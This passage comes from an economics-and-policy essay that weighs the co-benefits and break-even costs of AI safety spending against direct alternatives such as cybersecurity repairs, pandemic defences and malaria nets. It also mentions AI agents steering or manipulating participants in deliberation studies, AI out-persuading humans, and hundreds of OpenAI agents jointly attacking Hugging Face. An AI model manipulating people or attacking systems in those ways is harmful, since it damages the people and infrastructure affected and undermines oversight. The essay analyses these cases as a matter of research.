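The simulations say little about what real people would decide. Anthis and colleagues didn't compare the characters' budgets with those of a matching human sample, and they consider it unlikely that the characters resemble any real population. They did, however, let 746 Americans try the system. Each person went through three processes, in random order and on different topics:

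| Process | What the person does | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argues in a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Talks to one agent, which then argues on the person's behalf | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Talks to one AI model, which writes the budget alone | 6.1 |

In the paper's main result, the agents recovered 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. These percentages do not measure how accurately the agents imitated people. The satisfaction figure depends on the questionnaire, since the same calculation gives about 58 and 40 percent on the paper's other two measures of satisfaction.

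Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one complained, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." "Direct discussion" meant one human talking with four machines, so the study doesn't show how agents compare with a conversation between citizens. Opinions split evenly when the researchers asked about that comparison.

Like the Habermas Machine, the agents have not changed any policy. Anthis and colleagues also say that such a simple budget task makes it hard to detect whether the group's decisions changed, let alone improved. The most plausible use, which they suggest, is in discussions that ordinary people could never attend because the discussions are too technical or depend on confidential information. The alternative there would be no public input, so even a stubborn, long-winded agent may be an improvement.

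### AI that persuades

An AI tool that helps people reach agreement could also steer them toward a particular position. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

In the Habermas Machine's main result, group members moved closer together after reading text that an AI had written, while people who only exchanged opinions did not. Tessler and colleagues checked whether bias in the AI explained the shifts and concluded that it didn't. That is reassuring about the model they tested, but it doesn't rule out bias in a similar tool that a town buys from a company with an interest in the outcome. The whole group reads the one text that the AI writes, and a small slant in it would be hard for any single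 member to notice.

In the study by Anthis and colleagues, people who argued with four AI agents then changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points. People represented by an agent changed theirs by 13.9 points. Some of this change may be learning, and some may be ordinary inconsistency between two answers to the same question. But AI agents can clearly influence people in a setting designed to collect their views, and 80 percent of participants were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

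Organisers can reduce the danger and still use the tools. They can publish the instructions and the voting rule, run the same opinions through models from several companies to compare the results, and keep the final vote among people who have seen the original opinions. The Collective Dialogues team combined AI with steps that didn't use it, such as having experts sift the AI's proposals or holding a final vote, and found that the public regarded the process as trustworthy and legitimate. Some safety researchers already test how persuasive models are, and these tests would help organisers decide which model to use. That would be a co-benefit of safety work, though a modest one until somebody chooses a model this way.

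### The California report and the law that followed

Better facts can also help legislators make better decisions, even when no ordinary citizen takes part. The strongest example comes from California. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on safety tests for expensive AI models, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three leading academics and policy experts to recommend an approach. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) invited comments on a draft and published the results in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* the following June.

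The report sets out eight principles drawn from research on AI and from the history of the internet, consumer products and energy policy. It doesn't support or oppose any particular bill. The most practical principles concern information. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that developers disclose more about their data, security and testing before release. They want legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models. They also want a system for reporting harm that occurs once people are using a model, so that regulators can see where existing law is enough and where it has gaps.

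Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The timing suggests that the report influenced the bill. At the start of the year, the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing centre. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added the publishing and reporting requirements in July, a few weeks after the report came out, and presented them as based on its recommendations.

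This is better evidence of a changed decision than any of the company consultations provides, but California might have passed such a law without the report. Wiener had also sponsored SB 1047, which the legislature had passed. Bommasani and colleagues note that lawmakers in Illinois and New York were already considering bills to make developers publish safety plans and undergo yearly outside audits. New York's bill became the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The report's most plausible contribution was to help produce a bill that the governor was willing to sign after vetoing SB 1047.

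The legislature did not adopt everything in the report. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, although the report treats third-party evaluation as a key way to increase transparency. The law also limits mandatory reporting to a short list of serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The report's broader idea of tracking harm from models in everyday use would have had larger co-benefits, because it could also have revealed fraud or bad medical advice.

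Whether a report improves a decision depends partly on what people make of the information. After the breaches of 2026, outsiders relied heavily on what OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI wrote about their own failures. A legal duty to report could make such accounts more reliable, but someone in government still has to read them and respond. This doesn't happen automatically. The American test results for DeepSeek-R1, for example, sat in the Commerce Department for months.

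It is also hard to say how much credit AI safety work deserves. The report falls within the definition because it is concerned with severe harm from frontier models, and people from AI safety organisations reviewed the draft. Narayanan also reviewed it, despite his doubts about planning for superintelligence. The governor who requested the report had just vetoed a safety bill and needed an alternative. A donor who had paid for some of the research behind the report could claim a small part of its influence on SB 53, but could not put a dollar value on that part, because nobody can observe what law California would have passed without the report.

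## How large the benefits must be to cover the cost

Funders usually can't find out how much a co-benefit is worth. In a break-even analysis, the analyst instead calculates how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost, and people then judge whether a benefit of that size is believable.

The mercury rule for American power plants shows why calculating the break-even point can help. EPA's two estimates of the deaths the rule would prevent were far apart, but both were well above the 1,200 a year needed to cover its cost, so nobody had to decide which estimate was right.

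The method works less well when the threshold falls in the middle of the range people find plausible. If a programme has to cut losses by 10 percent to cover its cost, and informed guesses about its effect run from 1 to 30 percent, the calculation only shows what people disagree about. A very low threshold can also mislead, because a 1 percent cut sounds easy but a programme that achieves nothing will still miss it.

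### Two RAND studies

Two RAND studies apply this reasoning to AI. *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, published by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger in October 2025, explores what must be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting and responding to AI risks to justify the costs, according to RAND. Jackson and Frelinger used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters as guides to the possible damage. The resulting scenarios cost from millions of dollars to billions or more, and even the largest would fall well below a national or global catastrophe, as Jackson explains in his paper on resilience.

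The break-even point depends heavily on how much each accident costs. For example, a hypothetical safety measure that costs $20 million a year would break even by preventing one $1 billion accident every 50 years or two $10 million accidents every year.

The second study is *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026). A one-sentence summary on the public discussion site Society Speaks (*인공지능 신뢰성, 안전성 및 보안에 대한 주요 국가 R&D 투자 현실 검증*, 2026) describes it as a break-even analysis of whether a major national investment in trustworthy AI could be justified under various plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs. Using several sets of assumptions is sensible because small changes to them can greatly shift the break-even point.

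### A $10 billion programme against cybercrime

Suppose a government spends K on a safety programme that also reduces cybercrime. Without the programme, criminals would cause losses of L a year. The programme cuts those losses by a fraction f for T years, so the total benefit is f × L × T. It breaks even when

f = K / (L × T)

With K = $10 billion, L = $20 billion and T = 10 years, f is 5 percent.

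This is too generous to the programme in several ways. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims, counted $16.6 billion of losses in 2024, somewhat less than the round number above. Money saved in ten years' time is also worth less than money spent today. To allow for this, an analyst replaces T with

A = (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r

where r is the annual discount rate. At 7 percent, ten years of savings are worth only 7.02 times one year's savings. Some of the fall in losses would also have happened anyway, because banks and software companies have their own reasons to fight crime. And research takes time to turn into products that people use.

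The table adds these corrections one at a time, so each row includes the ones above it.

| Assumption | Fall in annual losses needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Losses of $20 billion a year, ten years of benefits | 5.0% |
| Losses of $16.6 billion a year | 6.0% |
| Discount rate of 7% | 8.6% |
| Half of the fall would have happened anyway | 17.2% |
| No benefits in the first three years | 27.4% |

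The first row looks easy and the last looks very hard, although none of the corrections is extreme.

The loss figure could be too low or too high. Many victims never report a crime, so true losses are higher. But most of the reported losses came from fraud, such as fake investment offers, which repairing a web browser doesn't prevent. The 17.2 percent in the fourth row would drop to 3.4 percent if true losses were five times the official figure, and rise to 86 percent if the programme could affect only a fifth of the official figure.

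Reducing losses is also harder than reducing the number of flaws, because fixing only some of them may barely slow an attacker. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published counts of flaws and repairs, but f can't be calculated from these without knowing which flaws criminals would have used. A 17 percent fall in losses therefore looks ambitious for a general AI safety programme, which would spend most of its money on work that isn't aimed at crime.

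Actual spending is smaller, which lowers the threshold. Charitable funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. With the FBI's figure and a 7 percent discount rate, one year of that spending breaks even if it cuts losses by 1.6 percent for ten years. But funders spend every year, and each year's spending has to cut losses by another 1.6 percent. After ten years at the same level, losses would have to be about 16 percent lower than without any of the spending. Counting victims outside the United States would lower the required reduction, perhaps by a lot, because the FBI's figure mostly excludes them, though the research could protect them too.

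### The same calculation for pandemics

Pandemics are rarer than cybercrime but far more expensive. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate by the economists Cutler and Summers that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. Shulman and Thornley suggest that a pandemic this bad happens about once a century, which implies a risk of about 1 percent a year and an expected annual loss of about $160 billion.

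For a $10 billion programme that lasts ten years, the threshold is only 0.6 percent of that loss. It rises to 0.9 percent with a 7 percent discount rate, and to 1.8 percent if half of the reduction would have happened anyway. The loss estimate is rough and may well be too low, because Cutler and Summers assumed 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed number has since passed 1.2 million.

Nobody could check whether a programme had reached this threshold. With a risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one such pandemic in ten years is 9.6 percent. A programme that lowers the annual risk by 1.8 percent of its value would reduce this chance to 9.4 percent. That difference is too small for ten years with or without a pandemic to show whether the programme had worked. Effects on cybercrime would be easier to check because new figures come out every year.

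The $160 billion also covers pandemics of every origin. Clean air and fast vaccines could reduce the whole expected loss, but model safeguards and DNA screening only help against people who misuse biology. An AI safety funder who pays for these two measures therefore can't use the threshold that applies to air filters. If deliberate attacks accounted for 5 percent of the expected loss, an invented share, L would be $8 billion for safeguards and screening. Losses from attacks would then have to fall by 36 percent to cover $10 billion, again assuming that half of the fall would have happened anyway.

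Shulman and Thornley apply their figures to a large set of pandemic defences, including protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a nationwide system for monitoring water for new pathogens. They calculate that lowering the annual risk from 1 to 0.8 percent would be worth up to $32 billion a year. The pandemic items in their budget cost about $30 billion a year, so a reduction of that size would barely cover the cost. Shulman and Thornley expect the defences to do better, and call a one-fifth reduction in risk "easily achievable". That is a reasonable hope for a programme of this size, but it is a judgement about vaccines and monitoring, so donors can't use it to assess research on AI systems.

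### Why better policy has no such figure

There is no figure for the annual loss from bad AI policy that could be used for L. Victims of crime can report what they lost, and economists can estimate what a pandemic cost. But the loss from a bad law depends on what a better law would have done, and people disagree about which law is better. A rule that delays a new AI model protects some people from misuse and makes others wait for a useful product. Two people could agree on all the facts about such a rule and still disagree about whether it was an improvement.

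Suppose a city spends $5 million on consulting its residents about a rule whose effects are worth $2 billion. The consultation pays for itself if it makes the rule 0.25 percent better. This calculation is correct but almost useless, because nobody could detect a difference that small.

But leaving policy out biases the total. A funder who counts only benefits with a dollar value will prefer tools that repair software to a system for reporting AI accidents, even if the reporting system does more good. EPA's mercury figures had this problem because the agency put no dollar value on several kinds of harm. The bias can also run the other way, because badly designed rules do damage that the funder would also leave out.

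A partial solution is to calculate how much the unpriced benefits would have to be worth to cover the rest of the cost. If a $100 million programme has $70 million of priced co-benefits, better policy has to be worth the remaining $30 million. Donors still can't measure the value of the programme's contribution to a law like California's SB 53, but they can discuss whether it could plausibly be that large.

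### The price of a small reduction in risk

Stanford economist Charles Jones and, in a separate study, Shulman and Thornley arrive at much larger sums by estimating the direct benefit, which is the value of a lower risk of catastrophe. Their results therefore mostly don't depend on co-benefits. Both studies price the lives saved with the value of a statistical life, as the EPA did for the mercury rule.

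Researchers can estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay for a slightly lower risk of death. They can also look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

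These figures come from everyday risks. Applying them to a 1 percent risk that everyone dies is quite questionable, partly because people have limited money. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of 1 in 10,000 may not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid a risk a hundred times as large.

### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts from the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount, but he thinks it shows people will make large sacrifices to avoid risks of this size. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending around 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on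 how well the spending works.

In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The best division is the one where the last dollar does as much good against the risk as it would have done in consumption. Jones expresses this as

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk. V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured as a multiple of yearly consumption. η is the effectiveness of the spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones uses 1 percent for δ, 180 for V ($10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000) and 0.01 for η. These values give an s of 1.8 percent.

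He then builds a fuller version with more explicit guesses. He assumes that the risk is 1 percent without any spending, that half of it is avoidable, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. With these values, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. It falls to 8.3 percent if either the risk is 0.5 percent or a life is worth $5 million. These figures give no weight to future generations. Giving them a modest weight raises the 15.8 percent to 29.5 percent.

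Because all the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. For example, the risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, and the avoidable share of that risk ranged from none to all.

| Simulations | Average best spending, share of GDP | Best spending is at least 1% of GDP | Best spending is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case, no weight on future generations | 8.1% | 65.1% of runs | 33.1% of runs |
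| Modest weight on future generations | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Risk can be as high as 10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

The 65.1 percent is the share of Jones's chosen combinations of input values for which optimal spending in the model is at least 1 percent of GDP. Different input ranges would give a different share, so the figure is not the probability that spending 1 percent of GDP would be right.

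The cases where the best spending is zero are the most useful for a sceptical donor. In these cases, even the first dollar costs more than it brings back, which doesn't mean that AI is safe. Jones offers a quick test that multiplies three numbers: the share of avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the length of the period in years, and the value of removing all the avoidable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the result is below one, the best spending is zero. The main values give 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the result is 0.3. If spending is only a fifth as effective, it is 0.6.

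### A problem with the units

Some numbers in Jones's January 2025 draft seem inconsistent. The draft values removing all the avoidable risk at 60 percent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would total 158 percent of one year's GDP, more than twice that value, and would still leave some of the avoidable risk.

The cause appears to be that the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods. It therefore compares the benefit with one year of spending, when people would have to pay for ten. With both in the same units, the first dollar returns only about 42 cents at Jones's main values, and the best amount to spend is zero. The averages in the table would also be lower, and the best amount would be zero more often.

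This correction weakens the short formula's conclusion less. It lowers the formula's result from 1.8 percent of GDP a year to about 0.18 percent. For the United States, that is still about $50 billion a year, far more than charities and government institutes spend on AI safety.

The short formula and the full model give different answers because they treat early spending differently. In the short formula, a 1 percent rise in spending always lowers the risk by 0.01 percent. When total spending is tiny, a 1 percent rise costs little, so each dollar does a lot of good. In the full model, the effect of the first $10 billion, about 1/2,800 of American GDP, follows from the guess about spending a whole year's GDP. It lowers the risk by roughly one in 800,000. The short formula is probably closer to how research works, since the first researchers can take up the most promising ideas. But its value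 for η is a guess, and the recommendation depends directly on it.

The published version, in a University of Chicago Press book, also concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios considered. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), Jones said that a 1 percent probability of catastrophe is enough reason to want action. This is true only if the spending works well enough, as his own results of zero spending show. Jones is on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, according to Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, although he wrote the paper before he moved.

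### Shulman and Thornley's ordinary cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley want to show that governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They think voters would reject a policy that imposed extreme costs on living people for the sake of people who may never exist. Their main calculation therefore counts only American lives and uses the same methods as American agencies:

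1. They take the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade.
2. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of under 9 billion. This gives each American about a 1 percent risk of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
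3. They propose a set of measures against all three dangers that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume that these would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
4. That reduction saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 percent.

The benefit exceeds the cost by more than half, even with the low value of life and high discount rate that Shulman and Thornley chose. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. With a life valued at $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3 percent and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. Under another common method,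 which values a year of healthy life at $100,000, the smaller reduction in risk is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the cost.

Shulman and Thornley's assumption about effectiveness has the least evidence behind it. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and argue that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar, and many readers will agree, but the thought experiment provides no data on what the measures do.

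At a value of $646 billion for each 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, the $400 billion programme has to lower the risk by 0.062 points to break even, which is about 3 percent of a 1.85 percent risk. If the true risk for the decade is a tenth as large, the programme has to remove a third of it, which is much harder to believe. The risk could be lower than Shulman and Thornley assume even if Ord is right about AI. His estimate covers any catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's potential, including ones in which people lose control of their future but fewer than 5 billion die.

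Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion of spending, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance and most of the rest for pandemic defences. The whole proposal could therefore be a good investment even if the AI spending achieved nothing.

The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's programme can be tested separately. On their cautious values, spending $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. This is more than ten times the effect that Jones's full model predicts for the same spending, and about one sixty-fifth of the effect that Shulman and Thornley assume for their whole programme. People who think there is a serious chance of an AI catastrophe will probably find a reduction of that size easy to believe, but those who think today's research will be irrelevant to AGI have no reason to accept it, and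 no experiment so far can show who is right.

Co-benefits would lower this threshold slightly. Suppose the $10 billion also cut the losses the FBI reports by 2 percent for ten years. At a 7 percent discount rate, this would be worth $2.3 billion, so the direct benefit would have to cover only $7.7 billion. The required reduction in risk would fall from 0.0015 to 0.0012 percentage points.

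## Whether the same money would buy more if spent directly

Spending that covers its cost can still be a poor choice if the money could have done more elsewhere. Economists call the value of the best alternative use the opportunity cost. A break-even analysis leaves this out because it compares the spending only with leaving the money unspent. Most foundations have already decided to give their money away, so they need to compare a grant with the next best grant.

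Take the earlier project again, with a cost of $100 million, a direct benefit of $1 billion if AGI arrives in time and co-benefits of $40 million. Compared with leaving the money unspent, it is worthwhile if the probability p of AGI arriving in time exceeds 6 percent. Now suppose the same $100 million would bring benefits of $150 million elsewhere. The project then has to beat $150 million:

p > ($150 million − $40 million) / $1 billion = 11%

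A donor who puts p at 8 percent values the project at $120 million. That is more than it costs, but the alternative would do $30 million more good.

Co-benefits still matter in this comparison because they lower the threshold for p from 15 percent to 11 percent, which changes the decision for donors whose p lies between the two. But "no-regret" is a misleading name. Even if the co-benefits were worth $100 million, so that the project would pay for itself without AGI, a donor with a p below 5 percent should still choose the alternative.

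The best alternative also depends on who is paying. A cybersecurity agency can't spend its budget on vaccines, but a private donor can fund anything and so faces the hardest comparison.

### Aiming at the problem itself

Economists have a general reason to expect direct spending to do better. Under the principle of targeting, the cheapest way to reach a goal is usually a measure aimed directly at it. For example, if aluminium production causes pollution, the government should tax the pollution rather than the aluminium (Econlib, 2017).

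*Should We Tax Trade?* (Costinot and Werning, 2026) compares using a badly aimed tool to "acupuncture with a fork". If a government wants a domestic industry to produce more because its know-how spreads to other firms, a tariff on imports would achieve this, but it would also raise prices, so people would buy too little of the product. A subsidy to the producers raises output without raising prices, and once it is at the right level, the tariff is no longer justified. Similarly, the better a government already protects its hospitals from hackers, the smaller the co-benefit of an AI safety grant that makes them safer.

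Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf (1999), in *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry*, estimated how much is lost by taxing a polluting company's output instead of its pollution. A tax on pollution encourages the company to produce more cleanly and also raises its prices, which reduces demand. A tax on output only reduces demand. A petrol tax, for example, makes people drive less but doesn't reward them for fitting pollution control equipment. With plausible values in their model, the tax on output brought less than half the gain of the tax on pollution.

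That fraction comes from a model of taxes and can't be applied to grants, but the same reasoning holds. Someone who pays for hospital security can choose the cheapest improvement, such as better passwords, faster updates or another employee. An AI safety grant helps the hospital only if the research happens to produce something the hospital can use.

The principle of targeting has exceptions. In *A note on optimal taxation in the presence of externalities*, Kopczuk (2003) proved that it holds whatever other taxes a government uses, as long as the government can tax the harmful product directly. He warned that it may fail when tax evasion and administrative costs are taken into account. In *Is There a Principle of Targeting in Environmental Taxation?*, Liu and Shiell found that one version of it fails when a government must also raise revenue through taxes that distort the economy. Fullerton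 and his co-authors left out the cost of measuring pollution, which can be high enough to make the cruder tax better.

Sometimes the direct tool doesn't exist. A country can't tax emissions from foreign factories, so Costinot and Werning accept that a tariff may be its best option. A foundation is often in the same position, since it can't order a hospital to install updates or make a software company pay for the damage its flaws cause. But even when an indirect tool is worth using, it may be worth using only a little. Costinot and Werning calculate that a government whose only other way to redistribute income is an income tax should set a tariff of just 0.07 percent on Chinese imports to reduce wage inequality.

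### Direct purchases in three fields

A donor can pay people to repair security flaws in software. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme spent at most about $37,000 for each repair that maintainers accepted. At that price, $100 million would buy about 2,700 repairs. These would match the $150 million alternative if the average repair prevented about $55,000 of damage, but nobody knows whether it prevents that much. Criminals never exploit most flaws, though a single flaw in widely used software can cause far more damage than that.

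A donor could also pay to rewrite exposed software in a safer programming language. In C, a programming mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite the computer's memory. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. But rewriting is slow and can introduce new errors, so safer languages make most sense for new programs and for the parts of old ones that attackers can easily reach. The cost per prevented break-in is as uncertain for rewriting as it is for repairs.

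Shulman and Thornley's package of pandemic defences, which includes monitoring water for new pathogens, would return about $1.07 for each dollar if it cut the risk by a fifth. If that package were the alternative, the AI safety project would need a p of 6.7 percent instead of 6. But the $1.07 counts only pandemics. A fair comparison would also include the side benefits of direct alternatives, such as the reduction in ordinary flu from better ventilation.

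A citizens' assembly is harder to compare because organisers can budget for invitations, members' pay and experts, but can't put a value on better advice. OpenAI spent $1 million on ten trials of public input and reported no resulting change to its models, while the consultations on donated kidneys took years to produce a rule that people praised. An assembly on how to prevent serious harm from AI is also already AI safety work, which makes the comparison less clear-cut. The objection applies to donors who fund technical research in the hope of better policy. They would do better to fund an assembly, provided the government convening it has promised to respond to its recommendations.

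### Saving lives for a few thousand dollars

Some critics look outside these three fields. Cost-benefit studies in rich countries value a prevented death at millions of dollars, while some health charities prevent one for a few thousand. The Life You Can Save's *How Much Are We Willing to Spend to Save a Life?*, by a former head of economic analysis at EPA, makes this contrast. The mercury rule, for example, cost about $0.9 million to $2.3 million for each death it avoided, on EPA's own estimates.

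GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends grants, recently made its largest grant ever, $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It expects the grant to prevent about 67,000 deaths, or roughly one per $4,100. The grant should provide 92 million nets, but GiveWell thinks half of them would have reached people anyway.

Shulman and Thornley valued an American life at $7 million, about 1,700 times the cost of preventing a death with malaria nets, and Jones used $10 million. At $7 million per life, the example project's direct benefit of $1 billion is worth about 143 lives. Spending $100 million on nets would save about 24,000 lives at GiveWell's estimated rate. The nets would save more lives than the project's direct benefit is worth even if AGI were certain to arrive in time.

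Real AI safety work could do much better than the invented project, since a catastrophe might kill billions. If $100 million of work lowered the chance of a catastrophe with 5 billion deaths by about 1 in 200,000, it would save as many lives as the nets. That is roughly 30 times the reduction per dollar that AI spending needs to break even on Shulman and Thornley's cautious values. Their $400 billion programme would save fewer lives per dollar than the nets. With the risk reduction they assume, it would save a life somewhere in the world for about $80,000, or $16,000 on their preferred estimate.

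Shulman and Thornley can reply that they were asking what a government should spend to protect its own citizens, and that governments rarely choose between that and mosquito nets abroad. This is a fair defence of public spending but not of charitable spending. Donors can still appeal to future generations, whom a catastrophe might prevent from existing, but that argument relies on the direct benefit of safety work, not its co-benefits.

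Doubts about the estimate for nets can't close the gap either. GiveWell calls its estimates extremely rough, and in 2011 it found that errors had put another organisation's published figure for a different health programme off by a factor of about 100. If the estimate for nets were too low by the same factor, saving a life would cost about $410,000, still far below $7 million. Further grants may also do less good per dollar than past ones. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered grants that were at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, while its average grant was about 16 times as cost-effective. If further spending on nets did half as much good per dollar as the Congo grant, saving a life would cost about $8,000.

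Coefficient Giving, the largest charitable funder of AI safety, makes this kind of comparison when it decides how much to give. It has committed $1 billion to grants that GiveWell recommends, and it expects its 2026 funding to bring the least cost-effective of these grants roughly level with its own minimum standard. Donors who rely on co-benefits could apply the same test to their AI safety grants, counting only the co-benefits, but few would be likely to pass.

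### Suspicious convergence

Lewis (2016), in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, gives a reason to distrust people who say that their favourite cause is best for everything. He imagines a man who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend says that she mainly cares about human welfare, the man answers that the opera is best for that too. She has good reason to suspect that he likes opera and looked for arguments to support it.

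Lewis accepts that what is good for one goal is often fairly good for another. Fast runners tend to throw well, because both skills depend on fitness. But the fastest runner is rarely the best thrower, partly by chance and partly because top athletes train for one event to the detriment of the other.

Suppose a funder scores 100 projects on two goals, the scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between the two goals is 0.5. The best project for the first goal will on average score 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on that goal, but only 1.25 above the mean on the second. About ten projects will usually score higher than that on the second goal.

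A donor loses a lot from a gap like this when the best options are far better than the rest. Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life* points out that the cost-effectiveness of different ways to do good varies immensely. Lewis notes that extreme scores also make one option more likely to be best for both goals, but if each goal has a different best option, a donor who picks the wrong one loses more.

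Lewis also describes how to recognise the mistake. A new reason to care about something should change people's choices, so it is suspicious if they only use it to defend what they already did. A funder persuaded by co-benefits should therefore shift money between AI safety projects, for example from supervising superhuman systems towards repairing hospital software. If the grants stay the same, the funder is probably citing co-benefits to win over critics.

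Two of Lewis's five examples are claims that giving to animal welfare or global poverty charities is also best for the distant future. He couldn't think of good examples among people who already work on the distant future, and suspected his own bias might be the reason. The co-benefits argument could be such an example. Lewis also notes that a biased person can still be right, so suspicion is a reason to check the claim rather than dismiss it.

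### When good co-benefits are enough

Defenders can reply that they never said AI safety was the best way to improve cybersecurity. A donor with a p of 12 percent should prefer the example project to the $150 million alternative, even though the project's co-benefits are worth only $40 million. This answers Lewis only for people who give AGI a substantial chance of arriving in time. A donor whose p is zero should fund the project only if its co-benefits alone beat the best alternative, which is the kind of coincidence Lewis warns about. The argument therefore works best on people who were already close to funding the work, and fails to persuade the sceptics it is meant for.

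One project that serves two goals can cost less than two separate programmes. Suppose a $100 million safety project also produces $40 million of co-benefits. If the best alternative returns $1.50 for each dollar, a donor could buy benefits of the same value directly for about $27 million. The combined project is therefore the better deal if a narrower one with the same direct benefit and no co-benefits would cost more than $73 million. Tests of persuasion, which also inform work against fraud, may well meet this condition. Research on supervising superhuman systems probably wouldn't, since making it useful to a hospital would take a lot of extra work.

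Some defenders add that AI safety is neglected, so cheap gains are still available. This argument was more convincing when the field was smaller. Charitable funders expect to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and the best projects may already have funding. Some direct alternatives, such as securing benchtop DNA machines, look at least as neglected.

### What companies would pay for anyway

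A donor also has to ask whether companies would have done the work themselves. They have good commercial reasons to make AI reliable and secure, because customers won't pay for an agent that deletes their files. In the policy memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) calls for more federal research money but accepts that companies will fix failures that hurt their profits, such as chatbots that give bad customer service or self-driving cars that crash. Customers demand these fixes, and the companies worry about liability.

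Kraprayoon expects companies to spend too little on three other problems:

- Research into why models develop unexpected abilities is expensive and brings little immediate income.
- Protecting AI systems from foreign governments may take years of research, and companies may fail to coordinate on it without a clear sign that somebody will buy the result.
- When many agents interact and something goes wrong, it can be unclear whose agent caused the damage and who is liable.

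The last problem was fairly theoretical when the memo appeared in June 2025. A year later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together. OpenAI ran all the agents, so it was at least clear whose they were. If agents from ten companies did the same, each company could blame the others, and none would have much reason to pay for prevention.

Competition weakens companies' incentive to pay for safety research. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* argues that market pressure, rivalry between executives and uncertain returns push companies to build stronger models before they learn to make them dependable. The group has an interest in this argument because it campaigns for public funding of the research, but Anthropic has also given competition as a reason for dropping a safety promise. If a company publishes a better way to contain agents,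 its competitors can also use the method for free.

These reasons are convincing, but they create a problem for the co-benefits argument. Companies tend to fund work with clear benefits today, such as making agents reliable enough for a bank, because they can sell it. The research they neglect is often the kind whose present-day value is hardest to show. A donor is most likely to find co-benefits that are real and additional where the people who gain can't pay much, such as users of free software or small water companies.

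Kraprayoon's own plan could run into this problem. He proposes a research consortium in which companies contribute models and computing power, and in return government-funded researchers work on the companies' difficulties in putting AI to use. The companies would keep the full right to use the results commercially. He notes that they need better security to win customers in regulated industries, so some of them might have paid for the research without the government.

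### Does public research money replace private money?

The best evidence on this comes from defence research. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) used 23 years of data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and records of French companies and their research subsidies. Differences in how countries' defence budgets changed helped them study how companies respond to changes in government research funding. They found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research in the same industry or company.

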